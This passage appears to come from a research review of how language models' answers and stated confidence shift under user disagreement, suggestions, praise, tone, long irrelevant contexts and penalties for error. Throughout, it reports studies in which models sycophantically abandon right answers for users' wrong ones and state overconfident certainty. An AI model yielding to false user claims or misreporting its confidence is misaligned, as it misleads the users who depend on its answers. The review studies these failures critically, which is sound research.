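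Stronger evidence comes from the adviser with 50% accuracy, who is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question and so shouldn't change anyone's answer. Yet with its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. For advisers who were 60% and 70% accurate, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96. An ideal observer switches only when its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy, so its thresholds would be 0.60 and 0.70.

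The paper calls this underconfidence, which is true of the first answer, but on a two-option question, confidence that is too low in one option is too high in the other by the same amount. Suppose the model in the opening example started at 0.75 and its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should. Its confidence would drop to 0.27, so it would switch to the adviser's option and report 0.73 for an answer with a 0.44 chance of being right. The user would see only this final answer, in which the model is overconfident.

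The experiment measures whether a model uses what it is told consistently, so matching the ideal observer doesn't show that a model is calibrated either. What Gemma was told was false, because the adviser didn't exist. The researchers tested opposing advice on every question, so the advice was right only when Gemma's first answer was wrong. That was about a quarter of the time, whatever accuracy the message claimed. An ideal observer who started with 0.75 confidence in its own answer and believed the adviser was 90% accurate would have ended with 0.75 confidence in the adviser's answer, which is 50 points too high.

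### Opinions without a track record

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, instead compared how models respond to the user's opinion and to a third party's. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as the result of a negotiation, given a piece of evidence. In one version nobody offered an opinion, in another a named third party believed the outcome would happen, and in a third the user believed it would.

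They also asked each model how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen. Bayes' rule uses those numbers to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence, and the model's Bayesian error is the distance between that probability and the one it gave. Because the method doesn't need a correct answer, it also works for moral questions, but it measures consistency rather than calibration.

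Every model moved further towards an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a stranger. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, the extra shift was 1.16 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 76%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.07, which turns 50% into 52%. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.32 for the stranger and only 0.08 more for the user, so it responds mostly to opinions in general.

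The user's opinion had little overall effect on Bayesian error, with changes between −0.03 and +0.06 across six models. Atwell and colleagues show that these averages combine larger changes in opposite directions. In GPT-4o mini, for example, error rose by 0.10 where the model's probability had already been too high and fell by 0.10 where it had been too low. A rise was inevitable in the first group because they counted only cases in which the model moved towards the user, and raising a probability that is already too high moves it further from the target.

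A more serious problem is that the target is the same in all three versions, so the opinion gets no weight. Atwell and colleagues accept that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence, and they include the stranger to allow for this. That works if the user knows no more than a stranger would, but someone asking about their own negotiation presumably knows more.

Bayes' rule also implies that a model should give way more readily when it was unsure to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* with a method they call MUSE. They put each ten-option question to a model 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy of its answers, which is zero if they are all the same and grows as they spread out. In a separate conversation, the model chose among four of the options, and the user then proposed another, which was always wrong.

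| Questions | Switched, all samples had agreed | Switched, samples had differed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

These are averages over seven models, and the models vary a lot. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its samples had agreed and 77% when they hadn't. GPT-5.4's rates were 5.5% and 21.9% on economics but nearly equal on diagnosis, at 16.6% and 18.1%. Models also switched more often when they had often picked the proposed option in the first stage. That is sensible, since a suggestion needs less support if it was already plausible.

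Guo, Yan and colleagues call any switch at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and all other switches "uncertainty-driven conformity". These labels seem too simple. A model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, and it should take disagreement seriously from a user with a good record of spotting such mistakes. The standard wording, "Consider this alternative option", also didn't express an opinion for the model to flatter. Uncertainty doesn't justify every other switch either, because how far the model should move still depends on how often the user is right, and here the user was never right.

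Uncertainty doesn't fully explain why a model abandons right answers when someone disagrees. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, even when it had room for a full reply.

### Telling good objections from bad ones

If the user in a test is always wrong, a model that never changes its answer appears to have good judgment. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correction or Manipulation?* by having the user be right on some questions and wrong on others. They borrowed the idea of epistemic vigilance from research on how people avoid being misinformed. A vigilant listener accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones.

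For each of seven models they collected up to 150 questions that it consistently got right and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong. The user then disputed the answer and named another, which was wrong for the first set and right for the second. Apart from the answer named, the plain objections were the same in both sets. Let F be the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a wrong user, and H the share in which it gives in to a right one. Basta and colleagues combine them into two scores from signal detection theory:

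sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is how much more readily the model concedes to a right user than to a wrong one, and a negative bias means that it concedes readily to both. GPT-6 Luna gave in to 4% of wrong users and 46% of right ones, for a sensitivity of 1.64 and a bias of 0.92. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to 55% and 79%, for 0.68 and −0.47. DeepSeek accepted far more of the valid corrections, but mainly because it accepted so much of everything.

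Basta and colleagues didn't measure confidence after the objections, but we can calculate what it should be from their rates. The last two columns below give the calculated probability that a newly adopted answer is right, assuming the model started with 80% accuracy and a user who disputes a wrong answer always names the right one. "Selective users" dispute 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, as in the earlier example.

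| Model | Gives in to a wrong user | Gives in to a right user | New answer is right, every answer disputed | New answer is right, selective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
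| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.20 | 0.43 |

A model that can tell correct objections from incorrect ones can adopt a user's answer and remain fairly confident. A model that gives in to nearly everyone should report low confidence in the answers it adopts, and how low depends on the users. Basta and colleagues asked for stated confidence, but it mostly fell between 83 and 99 out of 100 even for incorrect answers, so they couldn't use it to sort the questions. If DeepSeek reported 0.83 after giving in to a user who disputes everything, it would be overconfident by 0.57.

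Models conceded more often to users who cited a textbook than to users who simply disagreed. DeepSeek conceded 97% of the time when a user who cited a textbook was wrong, and 93% of the time when the user was right. The textbooks were real only when the user was right, so recognising real titles would have helped a model decide when to concede, but DeepSeek evidently didn't use this clue. More forceful wording had little added effect on most models and made the two GPT-6 models less likely to concede.

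Telling models to be careful mostly shifted the bias. When Llama was instructed to change an answer only for reasons that held up on re-examination, its rate of conceding to users who claimed authority fell from 97% to 11% when the user was wrong, and from 99% to 38% when the user was right. Many experiments on sycophancy measure only resistance to bad objections, and by that measure the instruction would have looked very successful.

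The sensitivity scores also have a weakness, because users who are right dispute different questions from users who are wrong. The questions a model consistently gets wrong are probably harder, and it may change its answers to them more readily for that reason alone. The selection also leaves out every question the model answers inconsistently, and the results of Guo, Yan and colleagues suggest that objections matter most on those questions.

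### What each study assumes about the user

All four studies find that models often shift in response to disagreement when, by the study's own standard, they shouldn't. Kumaran and colleagues and Guo, Yan and colleagues also find that models give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones, which is the right direction even where the size of the shift is wrong. But the four standards assume very different users.

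| Study | Who disagrees | How often the disagreement was right | What counts as a good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | An adviser with a stated accuracy of 50–100% | About 25% | Believe the stated accuracy |
| Atwell and colleagues | A user with an opinion | Not measured | Give the opinion no weight |
| Guo, Yan and colleagues | A user who proposes another option | Never | Keep the answer if all samples agreed |
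| Basta and colleagues | A user who names another answer | About half the time, by design | Give in more to right users than to wrong ones |

The same behaviour can therefore pass one test and fail another. A model that lowered its confidence from 0.80 to 0.57 after every objection would suit the selective users in the example. In *BASIL*, its Bayesian error would increase if it had started at the right probability, and on a benchmark where every answer is disputed, it would be underconfident. Only Basta and colleagues' approach avoids assuming how often users are right, because it reports the two rates separately.

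## Experiments with user suggestions, praise and wording

A user can influence a model before it answers by suggesting an answer with the question. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) describe their paper, *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, as the first study of how sycophancy affects uncertainty estimates. Most of their tests used conversation forecasting, in which a model reads the start of a real conversation and predicts how it will end, for example whether both sides of a negotiation will be satisfied. They ran four open models on 800 such questions and also used 3,900 difficult questions about reasoning and general knowledge.

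The simulated user suggested an answer, sometimes claiming to be about 20% or 80% sure of it. The researchers asked each question once with a right suggestion and once with a wrong one, then sampled from the results to imitate users who are right 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time. Some simulated users were calibrated, so 20% of their "20% sure" suggestions and 80% of their "80% sure" suggestions were right. Others were right half the time, whatever confidence they claimed.

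To read the model's confidence, the researchers either asked for a rating from 1 to 10 or took the probability the model had given to the tokens of its answer. They then converted this raw signal z into a confidence p by Platt scaling:

log(p / (1 − p)) = αz + β

The constants α and β are fitted to a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. This method can spread the confidences out or squeeze them together, as temperature scaling does, but it can also move them all up or down.

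Their main measure compares Brier scores, for which lower is better:

Brier score bias = mean Brier score without a suggestion − mean Brier score with one

A positive value means that the suggestion improved the uncertainty estimates.

### Lower accuracy, better Brier scores

The models followed the user's suggestions closely. The table gives their accuracy in conversation forecasting when the user stated no confidence.

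| Model | No suggestion | Suggestion always wrong | Suggestion always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 16.6% | 93.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.6% | 11.4% | 92.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57.6% | 19.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 55.3% | 34.3% | 73.3% |

Wrong suggestions lowered Llama's accuracy by 45 points but improved its Brier scores. The average score was 0.27–0.29 without a suggestion and 0.19–0.21 after a wrong one, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. On the reasoning and knowledge questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average, but the Brier score stayed at 0.234. The Brier score worsened by at most 0.006, when a quarter of the suggestions were right.

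Sicilia and colleagues explain that the errors became easier to predict. If a model is right 62% of the time, reporting 0.62 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. If it is right only 17% of the time, reporting 0.17 for every answer gives 0.14. The score improves even though the reported confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This also explains the result on the other questions, where average accuracy fell from 57% to 43%. Both are 7 points from 50%, so the errors were as hard to predict as before.

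But the lower score is possible only if the scaling has adjusted to the suggestions. The definition of Brier score bias keeps the scaling fixed when the suggestion is added, whereas the researchers refitted it for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. The Brier score for answers without suggestions also changed with the mix, so they evidently fitted the scaling to answers with and without suggestions together.

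The choice matters a great deal, as the next table shows. It uses Llama's accuracies and assumes, for simplicity, that the raw signal is useless, so scaling assigns the same confidence to every answer in the sample used to fit it. Each pair of figures shows the result without a suggestion, then after a wrong one.

| Answers used to fit the scaling | Confidence | Signed gap | Brier score | Brier score bias |
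|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions only | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0 / +0.45 | 0.236 / 0.344 | −0.108 |
| Both kinds together | 0.39 / 0.39 | −0.23 / +0.23 | 0.287 / 0.190 | +0.098 |
| Each kind separately | 0.62 / 0.17 | 0 / 0 | 0.236 / 0.138 | +0.098 |

If a developer fits the scaling before users start making suggestions, the Brier score gets worse and the model becomes overconfident by 45 points. Fitting it to answers from both contexts together improves the Brier score but leaves the model underconfident by 23 points in one context and overconfident by 23 in the other. Fitting it separately for each context removes both errors but doesn't change the Brier score bias. A positive Brier score bias is therefore not evidence that a model is calibrated after a suggestion.

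The published figures look like the middle row. If each of the four models had always reported the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy across both kinds of answer, their average Brier scores would have been about 0.28 without a suggestion and 0.19 after a wrong one, very close to the measured values. This is an inference, because the average confidence in each context can't be worked out from Brier scores alone. Another of the study's results supports it. Across all types of user, confidence from ordinary Platt scaling explained at most 1.4% of the variation in whether forecasts were correct.

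When a chatbot rates its own answer 9 out of 10, the user sees a raw score. A developer can recalibrate that score after marking a sample of answers from the same context. The experiment tested recalibrated scores, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's stated confidence can be trusted after a suggestion. Recalibration also depends on how often the users are right. If a developer fitted the scaling to users who were always wrong, Llama's answers would get a confidence of about 0.17, but 93% of those answers would be correct with users who were always right.

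The model's explanations would give readers little warning that the user had suggested a wrong answer. Sicilia and colleagues asked six graduate students to rate how likely Qwen2's explanations were to change their minds. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion, and the students found explanations written after a wrong suggestion about as convincing as the others. Showing the students the model's stated confidence seemed to make them slightly more sceptical of explanations written after a wrong suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

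### How firmly the user puts it

Wrong suggestions from users who said they were only 20% sure did not make the models more accurate than no suggestion at all. They should have, because a user who is only 20% sure of "yes" on a yes-or-no question is implying that "no" is more likely. Llama's accuracy after wrong suggestions was 16.6% when the user stated no confidence, 12.8% at "80% sure" and 14.4% at "20% sure". Qwen2 72B responded most sensibly, but its accuracy rose only from 34.3% with no stated confidence to 37.9% at "20% sure", far below its 55.3% without a suggestion.

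When users were calibrated, their stated confidence affected the uncertainty estimates. Compared with no suggestion, Brier scores were 0.007 to 0.019 worse after "20% sure" and about 0.01 better after "80% sure". This is probably because the models followed users who were mostly wrong in the first case and mostly right in the second, while the same scaling was applied to both. With uncalibrated users, the scores changed by at most 0.006. Sicilia and colleagues also tried a scaling step that accounts for the type of suggestion.

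Whether the user asserts something may matter more than a percentage added at the end. In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and compared them with the same content phrased as statements, beliefs ("I believe…") and convictions ("I am convinced…"). Two language models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

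Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on sycophancy. Among the assertions, plain statements produced the least sycophancy and convictions the most. First-person wording also produced more than "the user believes". Having a model rephrase the assertion as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. But the questions had no factually correct answers, so the experiment measured neither accuracy nor confidence. The results suggest contexts worth separating in a calibration test, but they don't show that calibration differs between them.

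Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026, *AfriSyCo*) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in six African languages and kept the 1,415 cases in which a model's first answer was right. A follow-up message in English named a wrong option, either as a possible answer ("Candidate answer") or as the right one ("Correct answer"). Half of the messages also told the model to verify the question independently. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of phrases.

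| Follow-up message | Chose the wrong option, no request to verify | Chose it, asked to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Names it as a possible answer | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Names it as the right answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Every model had started with the right answer, so each of these choices lowered accuracy. Asking for verification helped much more when the user was tentative. Asserting the answer instead of proposing it had an average effect of 30 points, ranging from 20 to 42.5 depending on the set of phrases. In a separate test in Twi, paraphrasing the message cut the rate at which Qwen3 8B chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%.

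Awuni and colleagues treated the models' probabilities as diagnostics, not as calibrated beliefs, so their results cover accuracy but not calibration. Huang and Zhang's experiments had already suggested that "the user disputed the answer" is too broad to treat as one context, and the result in Twi suggests that even two paraphrases of one message can produce results too different to pool.

### Praise, criticism and politeness

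Direct tests of how tone affects confidence seem to be rare. The closest is an experiment in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put short remarks before the questions in eight classification tasks and asked three small open models to state their confidence from 0 to 10. Some remarks praised the model ("You are a genius"), some criticized it ("That's total crap"), and some were irrelevant ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). The table gives the average stated confidence, converted to a 0-to-1 scale, and its correlation with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

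| Remark before the questions | Stated confidence | Correlation with the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 0.861 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 0.865 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 0.881 | 0.13 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's probabilities. The increase after praise might be justified, because being told that its earlier answers were absolutely correct gives a model evidence about its ability. By the same reasoning, criticism should have lowered confidence. Irrelevant remarks raised confidence about 60% as much as praise did, so much of the effect may come from adding any text at all. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

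Confidence changed in this experiment, but Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy or ECE for each remark. If accuracy stayed the same, praise would have raised the signed gap by about 0.04. The weaker correlation doesn't measure calibration either, because the model's probabilities can be wrong. The three models also appear to be base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, so praise may affect commercial chatbots differently.

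Studies of politeness have mostly measured accuracy, and they disagree about the direction of the effect. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 questions in five tones. ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions out of 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports the reverse for philosophy questions, where very rude wording lowered the accuracy of a GPT model and a Llama model by about 3 points compared with neutral wording. Very polite wording also lowered the GPT model's accuracy, by about 2 points, while Gemini was comparatively stable.

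*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) reports that emotional additions to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 2% in every category. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 replies to prompts in three languages for qualities such as clarity and depth. They found that the effect of politeness depended on the language and the model, but they didn't measure accuracy or confidence.

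If tone didn't affect confidence, accuracy changes this small would shift the signed gap by only a few points, compared with 45 points for Llama after wrong suggestions. But none of these four studies measured confidence, so tone could have a larger effect on calibration.

Developers can also train a model to use a particular tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth gave more wrong answers. In its statistical analysis, the combination of warmth training and a user stating a belief accounted for about 3.4 extra percentage points of error. These results concern accuracy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured calibration after training a model to agree with users. Despite the title, ECE rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

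Research on flattery often examines how models praise users, rather than how users praise models. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) uses "praise calibration" to mean whether a compliment suits the quality of the user's work. A model could give suitable compliments and still be badly calibrated about its own answers.

### Rewording the instructions

Rewording only the instructions seems to have little effect on confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models. They asked the same questions with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of confidence across versions among answers that meant the same thing. On science exam questions, this standard deviation averaged about 0.01 for verbalized confidence,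 0.05 for P(True) and 0.06 for sequence likelihood.

Steady confidence can still be inaccurate. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, verbalized confidence varied by only about 0.02 between versions but had an average ECE of 0.61. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a similar pattern on difficult ten-option questions, where the models' stated confidence, averaged over several versions of the prompt, was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Asking for the confidence in a different way changed this gap by less than 10 points for four of the five models.

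The comparison in *Calibration Is Not Enough* leaves out cases where new instructions changed the answer's meaning, which are the cases where accuracy could have changed. The paper also reports calibration averaged over models, not separately for each wording. So the study shows that confidence in a given answer barely moved, but it doesn't test whether calibration held for every wording.

A second experiment suggests why confidence was so steady. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For verbalized confidence on the science questions, the extra difference averaged only 0.03, compared with 0.17 for sequence likelihood and 0.18 for P(True). For some questions, the differing answers were presumably all wrong, so similar confidence in them would be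 reasonable. But a score that depends mostly on the question will change too little when the answer changes from right to wrong.

A simulation illustrates the problem. One artificial score equals the true probability that a random answer to the question will be right, regardless of which answer the model gave. It has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look excellent in an ordinary evaluation. But if a user's suggestion changed a model's answer about the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney, the score would give Sydney the same confidence as Canberra. It would stay calibrated only as long as the model kept choosing among answers in the same proportions, and the experiments with suggestions show that users can change those proportions drastically.

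### Irrelevant text

A long, irrelevant context can make a model more confident in the same reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took Qwen3-32B's nearly finished solutions to mathematics problems and asked the model to rate its confidence in them in different contexts. With only the problem in the prompt, the model chose the highest of ten categories, "almost certain", for 62.0% of the solutions. This share rose to 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before the problem, and to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. The share was 78.4% when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation instead.

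These large percentages correspond to a small change in probability. The model nearly always chose one of the top two categories, which stood for 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. If each category is treated as its midpoint, the increase from 62.0% to 90.4% raises average confidence by only about 0.03. When asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model typically chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which changes average confidence by less than 0.001. Both shifts were statistically significant, but they would hardly matter to someone reading the number.

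The effect on accuracy was larger. In separate tests, the researchers put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. The accuracy of five more recent models fell by between 2.5 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 9.8 points (gpt-oss-120b). The models also reasoned more briefly, with gpt-oss-120b's average falling from 24,180 tokens to 11,876. Mathematical lemmas had nearly the same effect as Shakespeare on the two models tested, so the subject of the extra text doesn't seem to matter much.

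Shorter reasoning could explain the loss of accuracy, because the models checked less after finding an answer. Rodionov and colleagues took solutions written with Shakespeare in the prompt and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B then reached 68.3% accuracy with Shakespeare still in the prompt and 71.8% with it removed. The same starting solutions therefore led to worse answers in the longer context, where a calibrated model should have been less confident.

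If a model's confidence rose and its accuracy fell, it would become more overconfident, mostly because of the drop in accuracy. But the confidence results come from one model on one set of problems, and the accuracy results come from other models on harder problems. Nobody has yet shown both effects together. The researchers didn't measure calibration, and they note that their contexts are artificial.

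Real conversation histories can affect how readily a model agrees with a user. In *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without that history. A language model judged 59% of Claude 4 Sonnet's replies to be overly agreeable without the history and 71% with it, compared with 89% and 91% for GPT-4.1 mini. The increase didn't depend on what the earlier conversations were about. These figures don't measure accuracy, since personal dilemmas have no agreed right answers, and they don't measure confidence either.

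## Experiments with stakes and penalties for error

A user who writes that a patient's life depends on the answer gives the model a reason to be careful, but no evidence about whether the answer is right. If the answer was 80% likely to be right before the remark, it still is, unless the remark leads the model to make fewer mistakes. Stakes should therefore affect whether the model answers but not how confident it is.

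Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining ("I don't know") earns nothing. By answering with confidence c, a model can expect to score

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero when c > L / (1 + L), which gives the threshold for answering.

| Loss for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

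The formula includes no penalty for abstaining, but in an emergency, not answering can also do harm. If abstaining loses B points, the threshold falls to (L − B) / (1 + L). With L = 3 and B = 1, it is 0.50 instead of 0.75.

A model facing a loss of 3 for a wrong answer should abstain when its confidence is below 0.75, which changes its threshold for answering but not its probabilities. If it instead lowers its reported confidence from 0.80 to 0.65 while still being right 80% of the time, it becomes underconfident by 15 percentage points, and a user who applies the 0.75 threshold to the 0.65 accounts for the penalty twice. If the model checks its work and its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, its average confidence should rise to 0.88.

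Abstention can make calibration appear to change. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.9 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 65% of the time. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0. If a penalty leads the model to skip the second half, the gap becomes +0.05, although neither its confidence nor its accuracy has changed on any question. Testing whether stakes affect calibration therefore requires an answer and a confidence for every question at every level of stakes.

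### Penalties stated in the prompt

Most experiments with penalties count only abstentions and errors. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also measured calibration as the penalty rose. They told ten models from 2025 that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. They never mentioned the threshold to the models. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

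The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their accuracy and stated confidence barely changed as penalties rose. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam. In the second and third columns, the first figure is the average over all penalties and the second is the average over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are for penalties of 10 or more, in points per question divided by 1 + L.

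| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.886 / 0.888 | 0.506 / 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.687 / 0.670 | 0.567 / 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.512 / 0.506 | 0.473 / 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.858 / 0.847 | 0.740 / 0.741 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.934 / 0.935 | 0.822 / 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

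The two ECE averages never differed by more than 0.03 across the ten models and three question sets. The overall average includes the high penalties, so the difference between low and high penalties must be somewhat larger. Every prompt mentioned a scoring rule, so the comparison is only between penalties, with no ordinary questions as a baseline.

When accuracy is steady, the standard requires steady confidence, which Wang and colleagues rightly call desirable. But the models were steadily overconfident. To produce the last column of the table, the researchers took each model's stated confidence and abstained on its behalf whenever that confidence was below L / (1 + L). If the confidence had been calibrated, the expected score could not have been negative, because every remaining answer would have had an expected score of at least zero. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were much better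 than before but still negative for all ten models. GPT-5 nano was instead underconfident on the easy mathematics questions, so the rule discarded right answers and slightly lowered its score.

The models' decisions to answer or abstain had little relation to their stated confidence. GPT-5 nano's confidence on GPQA averaged 0.675 at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 0.91. It answered anyway, and only 0.5% of its decisions matched the threshold rule. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

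*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found much the same in 11 leading models, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time loses 9.1 points per question. The warnings mostly left accuracy unchanged, though it fell for some reasoning models. This part of the study didn't measure calibration.

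A likely reason is that models learn from tests with no penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets L to 0, so that guessing can never score worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding an explicit confidence target to each question, such as an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, together with the matching penalty. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their own formula, t / (1 − t), gives 3.)

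They call the intended result behavioral calibration, meaning that at each target t, the model should answer if the probability that its answer is right is above t, and otherwise abstain. This gives researchers another way to infer a model's confidence. If it answers a question at a target of 0.7 but abstains at 0.8, its implied confidence is between the two, and researchers can check whether 70–80% of such answers are right.

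Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four newer models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They told the models the reward for abstaining, which was equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for each error. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

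A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, which is one explanation, but a model that gave answers it correctly rated as only 60% likely to be right would also score below zero. Telling a wrong probability from a wrong threshold requires a separate measure of confidence, which the scores don't provide. A positive score doesn't rule out either error, because many near-certain answers can offset many that fall below the threshold.

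It isn't clear why these models adjusted and the ones in the other two experiments didn't. The experiments used different questions, mostly different models, and different descriptions of the scoring. One of the paper's sample instructions even gives the model the calculated threshold: "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct".

### Thresholds stated in the prompt

A model that is given the threshold directly doesn't have to derive it from a penalty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did this in the last of four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each.

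In the first phase the models had to answer. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, adjusted by temperature scaling. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, with an ECE of 0.046. They measured calibration only in this phase.

The second phase added an option to abstain. The prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and did so more often when its first-phase confidence was lower. It abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%.

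This caution reduced GPT-4o's right answers from 637 to 300 and its wrong ones from 363 to 134, so it lost about three right answers for every two mistakes it avoided. Under the scoring rule above, that is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is more than about 1.5 points.

In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

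Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answer options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks because the model always chose the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstention is very nearly the same as abstaining less. The pattern also came from questions chosen partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining. The intervention shows that this internal signal controls abstention, but not whether the intervention changed how likely the model thought its answers were to be right or only how willing it was to give them.

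In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose, so the instruction moved its threshold, but the threshold did not match T. The table uses the equation the researchers fitted to GPT-4o's decisions.

| Confidence in the first phase | Stated threshold at which GPT-4o abstains half the time | Correct value |
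|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 100% | 82% | 100% |

The change from answering to abstaining is also very gradual. By the same equation, GPT-4o would abstain on about 72% of questions where it was 80% confident if told to answer when its confidence was above 75%, and on about 18% if the threshold was 0. Raising the threshold by 10 points made the answers it gave only about 1.1 points more accurate. Part of this caution may come from the prompt, which described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, a sensible choice when there is no penalty for asking.

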